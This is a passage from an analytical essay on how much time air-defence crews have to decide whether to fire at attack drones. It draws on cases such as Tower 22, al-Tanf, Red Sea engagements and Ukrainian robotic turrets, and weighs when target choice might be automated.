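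This software could choose targets 50 times in the five seconds an operator needs for one decision. But she would be too late even for a single drone 100 metres away, because an FPV drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in little more than three seconds.

### A night's attack and one gun's share

A gun crew needs to know how many drones will be between its decision range and its keep-out distance at the same time. People arguing about human control often cite large attack figures, which are easy to misread. A national total for one night doesn't show how many drones a single crew faces at once, because the drones may be spread across a whole country and over many hours. No published source appears to count how many reach one gun together.

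Russia launched 317 drones on the night of 8 November 2026. If one in 20 of them (an invented share) had come within reach of a particular gun, its crew would have faced about 16. Spread over eight hours, these would arrive half an hour apart, and the crew could treat each separately. If all 16 came within two minutes, they would be 7.5 seconds apart, which is slightly too close together for one gun but leaves enough time for an operator who needs five seconds for each. If they were propeller drones and arrived at the same moment, the gun could engage three, while the operator would finish approving all 16 nine seconds before her decisions came too late.

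Smaller attacks can be worse for local defenders. Hotters and colleagues recall the 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities, in which the Houthi movement sent 18 drones and seven missiles. These were a small fraction of a night's total over Ukraine, but they were aimed at a few sites. A crew can use its radar recordings to find the largest number of hostile tracks that were ever inside its decision range at once.

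## Which step ran out of time in real attacks

After a drone has got through, investigators can work the time budget backwards. They put the known times on one line and look for the step that used up the seconds:

first detection → identification → permission → first shot → impact

Subtracting each time from the next gives the length of each step. Investigators also need to mark when the maximum decision time ran out.

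The step in progress when time runs out isn't always the one that used the most time. The larger gun from the earlier examples needs seven seconds from decision to the end of the burst. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second crosses the last 200 metres in four seconds, so permission has to come at least 11 seconds before impact. In an invented log, the radar detects the drone 120 seconds before impact, the crew identifies it at 40 seconds, and permission arrives at ten, one second too late. Identification took 80 seconds and permission only 30, so it would be hasty to blame the officer who gave permission.

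A better test for each step is whether the defence would have worked if that step had gone normally and nothing else had changed. Sometimes it would still have failed, because no sensor detected the drone or the base had no weapon to fire. In other cases nobody began the step, and investigators have to explain a lack of attention rather than a lack of time.

| Case | Published time | What ran out or was missing | Main unknown |
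|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Tanf, Syria, October 2023 (first drone) | None | Identification | How long each step took |
| Eight US bases in Iraq and Syria, 2023–24 | 30 s to 2 min from detection to engagement | Mostly sensing | Why about 22 drones got through |
| Tower 22, Jordan, January 2024 | About 4 min from detection to impact | Identification, authority to sound the alarm, and a weapon | What the crew saw on the screen |
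| US ships in the Red Sea, 2023–25 | 9–20 s for many engagements | Ammunition, over months | Whether a person approved each shot |
| Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, March 2026 | About 10 s of engine noise | Sensing | How the drone escaped the sensors |
| Ukrainian gun teams against jet drones, 2026 | "A few seconds" to aim and fire | Aiming | How often the guns hit |

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a Shahed-101, a small propeller-driven attack drone, hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. The most detailed public timeline comes from the Army's investigation, described in a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). Just after 4 a.m., the base received an intelligence report that local militias were discussing a drone attack. At 5:30, the watch team was following an American surveillance drone as it came in to land. At 5:31, an unknown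 object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, and the explosion came at 5:35.

These times are given to the nearest minute, so the warning lasted between three and five minutes. At 75 mph (34 metres per second), the speed Pettyjohn and Campbell list for the Shahed-101, the drone was six to ten kilometres away when the warning began. Each identification task timed in the laboratory or the desert would have taken only a small part of the warning time.

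The crew never properly began to identify the object. The team and its surveillance camera were following the friendly drone, and investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess" the radar return. Crew members said they hadn't seen the attack drone, only two objects they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. The radar could not classify what it detected, and investigators also mentioned exhaustion among the night crew, who worked 12-hour shifts.

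The crew also "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", according to the investigators, and an enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge that night. Nobody ordered the base to take cover. Sounding an alarm requires less certainty than firing, because a false alarm only disturbs people's sleep, while a mistaken shot can bring down a friendly aircraft. Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler, who commanded bases in Iraq during the same months, write for West Point's Modern War Institute that bunkers saved everyone inside them, even when drones hit the bunkers directly. A warning during those four minutes could therefore have saved lives even if the crew had not fired.

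Tower 22 had only electronic defences, so it could not have shot down a drone, and automating the decision to fire would have made no difference. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that the militias' drones flew programmed routes by inertial navigation, which jamming does not affect. Four months before the attack, the Army's regional command had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training.

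The official explanation changed twice. In the first days, two officials said that the defenders had mistaken the drone for the returning American one, according to The Boston Globe's *Mix-up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, US officials say* (2024). Watling and Bronk's account matches this version. About a week after the attack, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported an initial military assessment that the drone had flown too low for detection. The final investigation found that the radar had detected it. Anyone who drew a lesson from the attack in the first two weeks would probably have blamed the wrong step. Some uncertainty remains because the Army withheld more than half of a report of over 4,500 pages.

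### Iraq and Syria

The clearest case of a human step taking too long was at al-Tanf, a US garrison in southern Syria, when two attack drones approached on 18 October 2023. The standing procedure required the crew to identify a drone visually before firing, and according to the account Pettyjohn and Campbell quote, this "took too long to establish". The first drone hit the base. The crew then acted with more urgency and destroyed the second.

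The same garrison stopped a drone on the same day, so its people could decide in time under some conditions. The comparison is imperfect, since a crew that has just been hit has much less doubt about the next object. But the delay seems to have come largely from waiting for a picture. One soldier in the region joked that if you waited to see a drone on camera, you would "see it all the way to the crash".

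Crews elsewhere in Iraq and Syria stopped waiting for a camera to show the object. They began to treat it as hostile if it was somewhere American aircraft were not supposed to be and was flying towards the base at the height and speed of known attack drones. Ferguson and Lemler explain that radar usually supplies the bearing, altitude, range and speed well before a camera shows anything. The new rule moved the decision range outward, from where the camera could show the drone to where the radar could track it, but a person still made the decision.

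The 2nd Brigade of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division shot down 93 of about 115 drones at eight bases between October 2023 and February 2024. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe the whole process as manual, with 30 seconds to two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone. Most of the soldiers who fired were not air-defence specialists. Their commander had authorised junior officers to decide how to respond and had required extra training, the opposite of the arrangement at Tower 22.

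This is good evidence that people can approve each shot against slow drones that arrive one or two at a time, but weak evidence about mass attacks. The largest attack the brigade faced was five Shahed-136s arriving 15 minutes apart, so the crew never had a queue of targets.

Soldiers said early detection was their biggest difficulty. Most of the radars had a range of four miles (6.4 kilometres), which Pettyjohn and Campbell say left less than a minute to respond. But a Shahed-136 flying at 115 mph takes about two minutes to cover four miles, and a Shahed-101 takes more than three. Defenders probably had less time than this because the radars detected some drones late, as some flew less than 100 feet (30 metres) above the ground and behind hills that hid them from the radar. At al-Asad, a base on fairly flat land in western Iraq, a better radar detected drones at 12 miles, and the defenders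 shot down 39 in a row.

The equipment also caused delays that someone reading a log might wrongly attribute to the operator. Radar operators needed up to 14 mouse clicks to examine a track and launch a weapon. At an assumed one second per click, a Shahed-136 would fly about 700 metres during those 14 clicks. Ferguson and Lemler add that early interceptor missiles took "an uncomfortable amount of time" to get ready for launch.

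Another fault looked even more like a slow decision. For several months, missiles fired at drones close to the base destroyed themselves before reaching the target, or failed to launch. The cause was a default safety setting that the manufacturers had not properly explained to commanders. In effect, the setting imposed a longer keep-out distance than the commanders would have chosen, so shots that were still useful counted as too late. Once commanders learned they could change the setting, the share of drones destroyed rose considerably.

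Nobody has published which step failed for each of the 22 or so drones that got through. The evidence probably exists, because the brigade stored radar and missile data from all its engagements, but the archive is on a classified network.

### The Red Sea

Engagements at sea were shorter and had better results. Between November 2023 and January 2025, American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, and no Houthi weapon directly damaged an American warship. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS *Carney* said many engagements lasted 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish".

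The quotation is weak evidence about how long anyone has to judge a propeller drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell do not specify when the timing began, or whether a person approved each shot within that time. The Houthis also fired cruise and ballistic missiles, which are much faster than their drones. A Shahed-136 covers only about a kilometre in 20 seconds, and a destroyer's missiles reach far beyond that, so the shortest engagements probably involved incoming missiles, or drones that the ship detected late.

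Ammunition was the scarcer resource. The Navy used over a billion dollars' worth of missiles, including 120 SM-2s and 80 SM-6s, and the Secretary of the Navy called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". Ships typically fired about two interceptors at each incoming missile and could not easily reload at sea.

Fred Pyle, a retired rear admiral, explained that crews fire at the longest possible range to give themselves "decision space", because an early miss leaves time to try again with a shorter-range weapon. A ship that saves its missiles and relies on its five-inch gun spends far less money but has to wait for the drone to come closer, which leaves the crew less time to fire. The crew would have plenty of shells for one drone, since the gun has 600 and fires 16 to 20 a minute, enough for 30 to 38 minutes of continuous fire.

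### Port Shuaiba, Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. The Associated Press later obtained the Army's report. According to the AP's account, carried by The Straits Times as *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 the loudspeakers gave the all-clear, and people took off their protective gear. About 20 minutes later, the drone came through the roof. No radar had detected it and no alarm had sounded.

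The only warning was an unfamiliar sound. The soldiers estimated that they heard it for about ten seconds, according to *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News report on KJLH's site. An official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said investigators concluded that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed. It also came down vertically, which made its direction of approach hard to establish, according to Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*.

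Ten seconds of warning would have been too short for almost any gun. If the drone flew at 103 metres per second, the top speed reported for the similar Geran-3, it was about 1,030 metres away when the soldiers first heard it. It would have reached a 200-metre keep-out distance after eight seconds. The larger gun from the earlier examples needs seven seconds, which would have left the operator one second to decide. Even a gun that fired by itself could not have aimed, because there was no track of the drone.

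As far as anyone can tell, then, the failure was in detecting the drone. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in UNN's *US did not detect the Iranian "Shahed" drone that killed service members*, said the Army would not publish how the drone got past its sensors. They also said investigators had found several counter-drone systems at the port. But one soldier told the investigators he knew of no air defence there, and another told them the regional command had said access to counter-drone equipment "was not a priority". If the soldiers are right, earlier detection could have let people return to the bunkers, but not shoot at the drone.

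### Ukrainian gun teams against jets

Ukraine's mobile gun teams, which chase drones with machine guns mounted on trucks, often know that drones are coming. But against jet drones they have only a few seconds to aim and fire, Lieutenant General Ihor Romanenko told 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian broadcaster. He thinks it is very hard for a person to use an anti-aircraft machine gun against targets that fast, and he wants that work automated.

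A faster drone is harder to hit because the gunner must aim further ahead of it. If the bullet takes one second to reach the target, this lead is 50 metres for a propeller drone at 50 metres per second and 111 metres for a jet at 400 km/h, the top speed that an interceptor manufacturer reported to Janes (2026) from radar tracks. A 5 per cent error in judging the speed then moves the aim by 2.5 metres for the propeller drone and 5.6 metres for the jet. The gunner also has to swing the barrel more than twice as fast for the jet, while judging its speed and the lead by eye, often at night.

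None of this affects how long the team needs to recognise the drone as hostile. If a radar network reports a jet at 20 kilometres, the team has three minutes before it arrives. Whether gun teams usually get that much notice isn't public, and a warning that a jet is in the area isn't precise enough to aim by. But the few seconds Romanenko describes are for aiming and firing, and he does not claim that the decision takes too long.

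The number of Russian jet drones has grown quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) cites estimates of about 180 in all of 2025, roughly 1,500 in July 2026 and more than 2,500 in August. On 1 October, Russia launched 97 attack drones during the day, 66 of them jets, according to air force figures in Inshe TV's *Вже є перші збиття реактивних дронів із турелей* (2026). Ukraine said it had shot down or suppressed 55 of the jets (83 per cent) and 23 of the other 31 drones (74 per cent). These are one side's figures for one day, and they cover every kind of defence, so they don't show how well the machine guns performed.

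### Sky Sentinel

Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian robotic turret designed to take over aiming from the gunner. It uses the M2 Browning, a heavy machine gun that entered service nearly a century ago. *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a U.S. Army paper on the system, puts its price at $150,000, not much more than the $126,500 that Pettyjohn and Campbell give for a single Coyote interceptor missile.

The turret automates most of the steps between detection and firing. Its cameras and software find and follow the drone, and its computer works out the drone's path and calculates where and when the bullets should meet it. According to the Ukrainian government description that austereaero summarises, the calculation includes the drone's speed and the wind, and the turret can rotate 360 degrees. Romanenko adds that the turret must be connected to radar. The US Army paper lists short range and bad weather as the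 turret's main limitations. Automation makes each burst more accurate and starts it sooner, but it doesn't extend the bullets' effective range.

Accounts of the operator's role conflict. The US Army paper describes a turret that detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously. Кравченко, in *Українські військові вперше збили російські реактивні БпЛА з роботизованих турелей*, writes that Ukraine's robotic turrets can open fire without direct action by an operator. Fakty's *В Україні вже збивають реактивні БпЛА з роботизованих турелей* (2026) describes a Ukrainian turret, developed through the government's Brave1 technology programme and used by more than ten military units, that finds, tracks and calculates, then waits for an operator to confirm with a button. It may be a different model, or the turrets may have more than one mode. Until someone publishes the settings used in combat, outsiders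 cannot tell whether Sky Sentinel's operator is in, on or out of the loop.

On 5 October 2026, the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said on Ukrainian television that robotic turrets had shot down jet drones, including the Geran-5. He admitted that he had been very sceptical. He credited machine vision and artificial intelligence with removing human error and improving the calculations, but said the turrets' range was still short because they used machine guns. Some of the turrets stand on bridges. President Zelensky had said the day before that Kyiv had more than 12, with eight more planned for the surrounding region.

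Ihnat did not name the model, so the link to Sky Sentinel is a plausible inference. His statement is also one side's claim in a war, with no published success rate. UNN's *У Повітряних силах заявили про перші збиття реактивних дронів рф з турелей* (2026) reports that Russia had launched about 100 jet drones over two nights, but nobody has said how many flew within reach of a turret, how many the turrets fired at or how many rounds they used. One hit in two attempts and one in 200 would both fit what he said. The claim makes it more likely that a machine gun can sometimes stop a jet drone, but it does not show whether a bridge with such a turret is reasonably safe.

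### Aiming too slowly and deciding too slowly

Romanenko's and Ihnat's remarks, along with the geometry, support the conclusion that people cannot aim a machine gun well enough to hit a jet drone flying at 400 km/h. Neither man offered evidence that people are too slow to decide whether to fire, and the turret with a confirmation button is designed on the assumption that they can decide in time. The turrets' success therefore should not be taken as proof that jet drones are too fast for a human decision.

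The time available to someone pressing that button depends on how soon she gets a usable picture. As an illustration, give a turret an effective range of 1,000 metres and a keep-out distance of 200, with one second of machine time, 1.5 seconds of flight time and a one-second burst. Against a jet at 400 km/h:

| Decision range | Free decision time | Maximum decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 6.5 s | 12.7 s |
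| 1,000 m | None | 3.7 s |

If an operator gets the picture when the drone is 2,000 metres away, taking four or five seconds to judge the target doesn't weaken the defence. At 1,000 metres, the same operator is too late, and the claim that there is no time to approve each shot would be true for that turret. No one has published the distance at which the Ukrainian operators get their picture, so we can't tell from the shootdowns which row of the table is closer to reality.

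A crew could check whether the operator's decision delays its turret's fire by logging, for each engagement, when the computer had a good aim with the drone in range and when the operator approved the shot. If approval regularly comes first, the delay comes from the drone's approach or the computer's calculations, and removing the operator would gain no shots. If the gun is regularly ready first, the gap between the two times is the delay the human decision adds.

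## Gaining seconds before automating the decision

If a crew finds from its log that the gun regularly waits for the operator, the crew can look for ways to save time elsewhere before letting the gun choose its own targets.

A crew can gain time by extending its decision range or by shortening its own delays, but the time gained from extra range depends on the drone's speed. One more kilometre gives the operator 20 seconds against a propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second, but less than seven against a jet flying at 150. Turning the gun two seconds faster saves two seconds whatever the drone's speed. A better sensor would have to add 100 metres of decision range to gain the same two seconds against the propeller drone, and 300 metres against the jet. Against fast drones, a crew should therefore check its own delays early, although it can save only as much time as those delays take.

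The next table shows how many seconds each measure adds to the maximum decision time. The size of each improvement is an assumption.

| Measure | Propeller drone (50 m/s) | Jet (150 m/s) | FPV drone (35 m/s) | Stops helping when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision range 1 km longer | 20 s | 6.7 s | 29 s | The gun cannot reach the drone |
| Camera finds the radar's contact 6 s sooner | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s | The drone is still too small to recognise |
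| Gun already points roughly the right way | 2 s | 2 s | Up to 1 s | The drone comes from another side |
| One alert per drone instead of three | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | No duplicates remain |
| Crew approves the shot itself instead of waiting 3 min | 180 s | 180 s | 180 s | The crew has nobody left to ask |
| Effective range 2 km longer | None, but 40 s more to fire | None, but 13 s more to fire | Not possible for a small turret | The crew cannot judge drones that far out |
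| Keep-out distance 100 m shorter (20 m for the FPV drone) | 2 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s | The protection cannot get any stronger |

### Detecting drones further out

The simplest way to extend decision range is to raise the sensor. Dominicus suggests masts or tethered drones. In the earlier example, a line of trees hid a low drone from a radar four metres above the ground until the drone was 1,750 metres away. On a 12-metre mast, the same radar would detect the drone at 3,000 metres, which gains 25 seconds against a propeller drone and eight against a jet-powered one. But the mast makes the radar easier for the enemy to see and slower to move.

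Defenders can also place sensors along the drones' route. The largest example is Sky Fortress, a Ukrainian network of microphones. Petrov's *Ukraine conflict* describes the first version, which its developers began installing near the front in the winter of 2022. Each sensor was a box containing an Android phone, which recorded continuously and connected to the internet through the mobile network. Software recognises the sound of an engine and compares the signals from several sensors to locate it. General James Hecker, the commander of US air forces in Europe, explained in Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) that gun teams then see the drone's route on a tablet.

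Hecker counted about 9,500 sensors at $400 to $500 each, for a total of less than $5 million. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's assistance command for Ukraine, gives about 14,000. It also says full coverage would take only 12,500, so it has probably combined press reports from different dates. The whole system costs more than its sensors. Tom Goffus, a senior NATO official, put the cost of covering Ukraine's airspace below 1,000 metres at under €50 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system*.

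In the best-known result, reported by Hecker, defenders shot down all but four of 84 attacking drones. This doesn't show how much the sensors contributed, because nobody has published results for a similar attack without them. A better indication is that Ukraine uses sound alone to track 20 per cent of the targets entering its airspace, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*. Without the sensors, Ukraine may not have tracked those targets at all. A US military publication on DVIDS reports that the network's accuracy fell by 3 per cent when Russia altered the sound of its drones, and that the developers restored it by retraining the software. These figures come from Ukraine and its allies. Lithuania has also deployed the system, according to Cazalet (2026) in *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Lithuania tests Ukraine-made SkyFortress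 system for detecting low-flying drones* reports that the Lithuanian trials will evaluate how well the network detects and identifies low-flying drones.

The network is suited to detecting loud drones. If Ukraine spread 14,000 sensors evenly over its roughly 600,000 square kilometres, they would stand about 6.5 kilometres apart, and each would have to detect drones up to about 4.6 kilometres away to leave no gaps. A sensor may be able to hear a Geran-2's petrol engine at that distance, but Dominicus gives a range of only a few hundred metres for small drones. A platoon worried about FPV drones would need its own microphones, placed much closer together.

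A sensor ten kilometres in front of a gun gives about 200 seconds' warning of a propeller drone and 67 of a jet, minus a few seconds for the sound to travel and the network to process it. Whether those seconds belong in the time budget depends on what the crew is allowed to conclude from a sound. Watling and Bronk consider sound a very reliable way to recognise a type of drone, but sound doesn't show who launched the drone or whether the line of fire is clear. They also find that acoustic tracks lag too far behind the drone to aim a gun but work well for pointing a camera. Zvook, a smaller Ukrainian network, was developing a sensor accurate to about five degrees, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At three kilometres, an error of five degrees is about 260 metres. If the rules require a picture before firing, the network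 can shorten the camera's search, but the operator still has to wait for the picture before deciding.

Early warning helps a gun team only if the drone comes within range. Russia then began flying Shaheds above 2,000 metres, Janes reported. At that height radar detects them more easily but machine guns cannot reach them, the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said in Kyiv Independent's *Russia has changed drone attack tactics against Ukraine to bypass air defense*. He says machine guns can reach an altitude of about one kilometre, according to RBC-Ukraine. A team under the drone's route may therefore have several minutes' warning but be unable to hit it. Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators, cites military leaders who say that gun teams' effectiveness outside cities has fallen to around 40 per cent. A gun team beside the target can still fire at the drone when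 it dives. Some Shaheds also fly only 10 to 20 metres above the ground, and Ihnat says in RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones fly as low as 10 meters* that gun teams do well against them.

### Cutting the delays before the shot

Suppose a radar operator reads out a direction and a colleague takes eight seconds to find the drone with a camera, whereas software could do it in two. Automating this handover would save six seconds and extend the decision range by 300 metres against the propeller drone and 900 metres against the jet. The extra time helps only if the camera shows enough detail at the greater distance for the operator to decide. Dominicus would also make the radar more sensitive and use image recognition to reject the additional false alarms, which would help only if the software rarely rejected a real drone.

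Pointing the gun along the likely approach in advance requires no extra equipment. A gun that turns at 60 degrees per second saves 2.5 seconds if it has to turn 30 degrees instead of 180. Ukraine does something similar with whole vehicles. According to the publication on DVIDS, gun teams wait at prepared positions until a control centre sends them to the route it expects a low-flying drone to take. Predicting the approach works less well when drones come from several directions at once, as Taran says they now do.

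A merged display saves the seconds that operators spend dismissing duplicate alerts. Ukraine's Sky Map combines data from radars and more than 10,000 acoustic sensors on a map with video, according to natoaktual.cz. But software may merge two drones flying close together into one, so the operator never learns about the second.

Simpler controls can save even more. At one second per click, the radar operators in Iraq and Syria who needed up to 14 mouse clicks would save up to ten seconds if they needed only four. Against a jet, ten seconds would add 1,500 metres of decision range. The American firm L3Harris says its Vampire rocket launcher reduces the number of steps in an engagement, but Shephard Media's *Timelines are measured in seconds*, a promotional interview, gives no times.

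### Letting the crew approve the shot

When a crew has to ask permission to fire, changing the rules can save more time than any new equipment. If the answer takes 180 seconds, letting the crew approve the shot itself saves all of that time, whatever the drone's speed. Unlike with advance authorisation, a person still looks at each drone before approving fire under this kind of delegation.

A crew that fires without asking permission loses a check by someone who may know more, especially about where friendly drones are. Watling and Bronk report that Ukrainian and Russian air defences have each caused a large share of their own side's losses of larger drones. But they argue that too many units launch too many drones for any headquarters to track them all. A crew that asks permission may therefore wait three minutes for an answer from someone who doesn't know where the friendly drones are either.

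Watling and Bronk propose ways to give the crew that knowledge directly. Larger drones could carry a transponder that replies to a coded signal, with the codes changed about once a day. Units could announce the time and route of outgoing attack drones, and returning reconnaissance drones could transmit a signal that changes every hour. Most quadcopters lack the power or carrying capacity for a transponder, so delegation is riskiest where both sides fly small drones in the same area.

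### Longer reach, outer layers and cover

A longer-range gun gives the crew more time to fire, but it does not let the operator decide any later. Watling and Bronk quote an industry expert who puts the effective range of a light 30 mm cannon at 1,500 metres and that of a 35 mm cannon at 3,500. If the larger gun has the same delays, the crew can fire up to four bursts at the jet instead of two, provided the operator decides within five seconds. Her free decision time falls from 18 seconds to five, and in practice to less than five, because the rounds take longer to travel 3,500 metres.

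Ammunition for such guns is expensive. UNITED24 Media's *Why Russia's Drone Swarms Are Getting Deadlier by Flying Higher* puts the price at about $1,000 per round for the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank with 35 mm cannons. A 20-round burst would cost about $20,000, which is also the article's figure for the price of a Shahed.

An outer layer of separate teams gives the defence more chances, each with its own operator. If outer teams stopped half of the ten propeller drones in the earlier example, two would get past the gun instead of seven. The main drawback is the number of people needed, which Watling and Bronk put at around 50,000 for Ukraine's mobile groups.

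Physical protection gains few seconds. If stronger walls reduce the keep-out distance from 200 metres to 100, the operator can decide two seconds later against the propeller drone and less than one second later against the jet. But walls and overhead cover protect people even when nobody fires in time. Smoke can block the camera's view on an FPV drone or a Lancet if the crew is warned early enough to release it, but it has no effect on a drone flying to satellite coordinates.

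### What rescues each of the four cases

If the operator needs five seconds, only the FPV drone seen late leaves her too little time. In the other three cases, she needs help only when something slows her decision.

| Case | What goes wrong | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | A three-minute wait for permission makes the decision 96 s too late | Delegation, or 4.8 km more decision range |
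| Jet drone | A 24-second decision costs one of two bursts | 1 km more decision range, or a handover 6 s faster |
| FPV drone seen early | A 12-second decision costs three of four bursts | 200 m more decision range |
| FPV drone seen late | A five-second decision comes 4 s too late | About 140 m more decision range |

For the FPV drone that first appears at 150 metres, the other measures add too little time even combined. Pointing the turret in advance saves at most one second, because the machine time is only one second. Cover that cuts the keep-out distance from 30 metres to ten adds 0.6 seconds. Together they raise the maximum decision time from 0.9 seconds to 2.5. Even if the rounds also arrived instantly and the target could survive an explosion right beside it, she would have 3.3 seconds, less than the Stinger teams needed to identify a jet. Delegation and a faster handover don't help,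 because this case already assumes that she may approve the shot and that no sensor detected the drone earlier.

A ring of microphones 150 metres out might help a fixed position. If each had the 200-metre range that one manufacturer claims, the crew could detect the drone at 350 metres, and the operator would have about six seconds. But she would have to judge it largely by its sound, and both sides may fly similar drones. A moving vehicle can't bring such a ring with it, so its crew has to rely on cover, smoke or a decision made before the drone appears.

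### Automating the aim and automating the choice

A turret can automate aiming without automating the choice of target. With automated aiming, a person picks the target, and the machine follows it, turns the gun, calculates the lead and may time the shot. With automated choice, software selects the target and fires without anyone's approval. A buyer can test for automated choice by disconnecting the operator's controls and checking whether the gun still fires at a new object.

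Automated aiming works even for a single soldier. Watling and Bronk mention rifle sights that help to calculate a drone's distance and speed and show where to aim. They also saw a remotely controlled heavy machine gun in Ukraine defeat a drone within five single shots. Better aim can make up for having less time to fire. If it raises the chance of a hit per burst from 25 to 50 per cent, one burst is more likely to stop the drone than two were before, which together had a 44 per cent chance.

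Automating the choice saves only the operator's decision time, which matters only if waiting for her means the turret fires fewer shots. If she takes five seconds to decide, that happens only with the FPV drone seen late, where automation gains a single burst. But the turret would then fire at an object that nobody had looked at.

Dominicus is more open to automation. He argues that a drone is an inanimate object, so a fully automatic decision may be acceptable in some cases, particularly if the weapon cannot hurt people. If it can, he wants rules of engagement and refers to the principle of "meaningful human control". A gun can usually hurt people even when its target has no one on board, because rounds that miss fall back to the ground.

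## Choosing when the human decides, and what the rules allow

When better sensors and quicker handovers still leave an operator too little time, a commander can move the human decision earlier. Someone can approve firing on a whole formation while it is still far off, or decide at midday what a turret may shoot at after dark. The table lists five arrangements, starting with the one that needs the most human time once an attack has begun.

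| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | If nobody acts | Error that becomes more likely | Budget it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | The operator | No shot | A drone gets through | Long enough for nearly all of the operator's decisions |
| Approval of a group | The operator, for all of it at once | No shot | A friendly aircraft in the group is hit | Several drones, recognisable well before they are in range |
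| Fire unless stopped | Software, subject to a veto | A shot | A harmless object is hit | Long enough for one decision but not for all of them |
| Advance authorisation | Software, within a commander's limits | A shot | The gun hits something that fits limits no longer valid | Too short during the attack, with time to plan beforehand |
| Automatic close-in fire | Software, by fixed criteria | A shot | The gun hits anything that moves like a threat | A few seconds or less |

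### Approving one drone or a whole group

The operator in the illustrative cases has time to approve each shot at the propeller drone or a single jet, but she can approve too early. If she approves fire on the propeller drone five seconds after it reaches decision range, the drone takes another 65 seconds to come within the gun's effective range. In that time it may turn away, or pass so close to another aircraft that the tracking software confuses the two. A careful designer would therefore tie each approval to one unbroken track and require a new approval if the system loses that track.

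An approval for a group should list the tracks it covers, so that the gun isn't cleared to fire on a seventh aircraft that joins six approved jets from behind. Group approval works badly against scattered quadcopters, because nothing shows that they are all on the same side.

### Firing unless someone objects

Guns that fire by default shoot at objects the operator has had no time to judge. Suppose six hostile jets and two friendly aircraft reach decision range together, at the same speed, and the operator can judge five of the eight in 25 seconds. If she takes them in no particular order, the remaining three will include an average of 2.25 hostile jets and 0.75 friendly aircraft. The hostile jets among those three get past if the guns need approval to fire, whereas guns that fire unless stopped shoot at all three, provided there are enough guns.

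Which is worse depends on the share of hostile objects and on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that an unjudged object is hostile, L the harm if a hostile drone gets through, and W the harm if the gun destroys something harmless. Leaving aside ammunition and falling rounds, firing by default does less harm on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × W

In the example p is 0.75, so firing by default is better only if a wrong hit is less than three times as bad as a missed jet. At a quiet base where one alert in 50 is hostile, a wrong hit would have to be less than 1/49 as bad as a missed jet. The gun's chance of hitting doesn't affect the comparison, because it applies equally to both kinds of object. If one of the unjudged objects might be a helicopter with people on board, W is so large that few commanders would accept firing by default.

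### Limits set in advance

For example, a commander using a turret to defend a power station against Geran-2s might authorise it in advance to fire at anything in a 30-degree sector that flies below 1,000 metres at 140–200 km/h, heads for the station and arrives between midnight and 6 a.m.

The speed limit excludes quadcopters and jets, but not a slow helicopter or a light aircraft. It can also exclude the intended target. Radar measures speed over the ground, so a Geran-2 with an airspeed of 180 km/h and a tailwind of 10 metres per second shows up at 216 km/h, which is outside the limit. The heading limit excludes passing traffic, but a weaving drone may repeatedly fall outside it. An enemy who works out the limits can also fly just outside them.

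Sector and period determine how often a friendly aircraft is at risk. If friendly drones pass the power station 12 times a day, spread evenly over all directions and hours, the expected number in the sector during the permitted period is:

12 × (30 ÷ 360) × (6 ÷ 24) = 0.25 per night

Cutting the period to two hours reduces this to one friendly drone in 12 nights. But friendly drones often come home from the same direction as enemy drones. If half of them use that sector, 1.5 fly through it during the full six hours, which is six times the first estimate. The commander then has to reroute them or give the operator a way to suspend the permission.

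Limits set in advance help least against an FPV drone seen late, which is where they are needed most. Both sides may fly similar small drones at similar speeds and heights, so no limit on speed or height separates friend from enemy. A commander can still keep friendly drones away from a position for a set hour and tell their pilots. This is practical for a trench or a depot, but much harder for a convoy moving through another unit's area.

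A person may still supervise a gun that works within limits set in advance, and she should be able to stop it if the time budget is long enough. If she can't, the commander's earlier decision is the last human judgement before the shot.

### Automatic fire at close range

Navies accepted automatic close-in fire long before small drones became a threat. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun, since 1980. In its automatic mode the system searches for targets, calculates from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, fires, and checks the result. The gun's range is usually quoted as roughly 1,500 metres, a distance an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses in five seconds. The ship's officers decide when to switch on the automatic mode. They can also use a mode in which the gun cannot fire until a person allows it.

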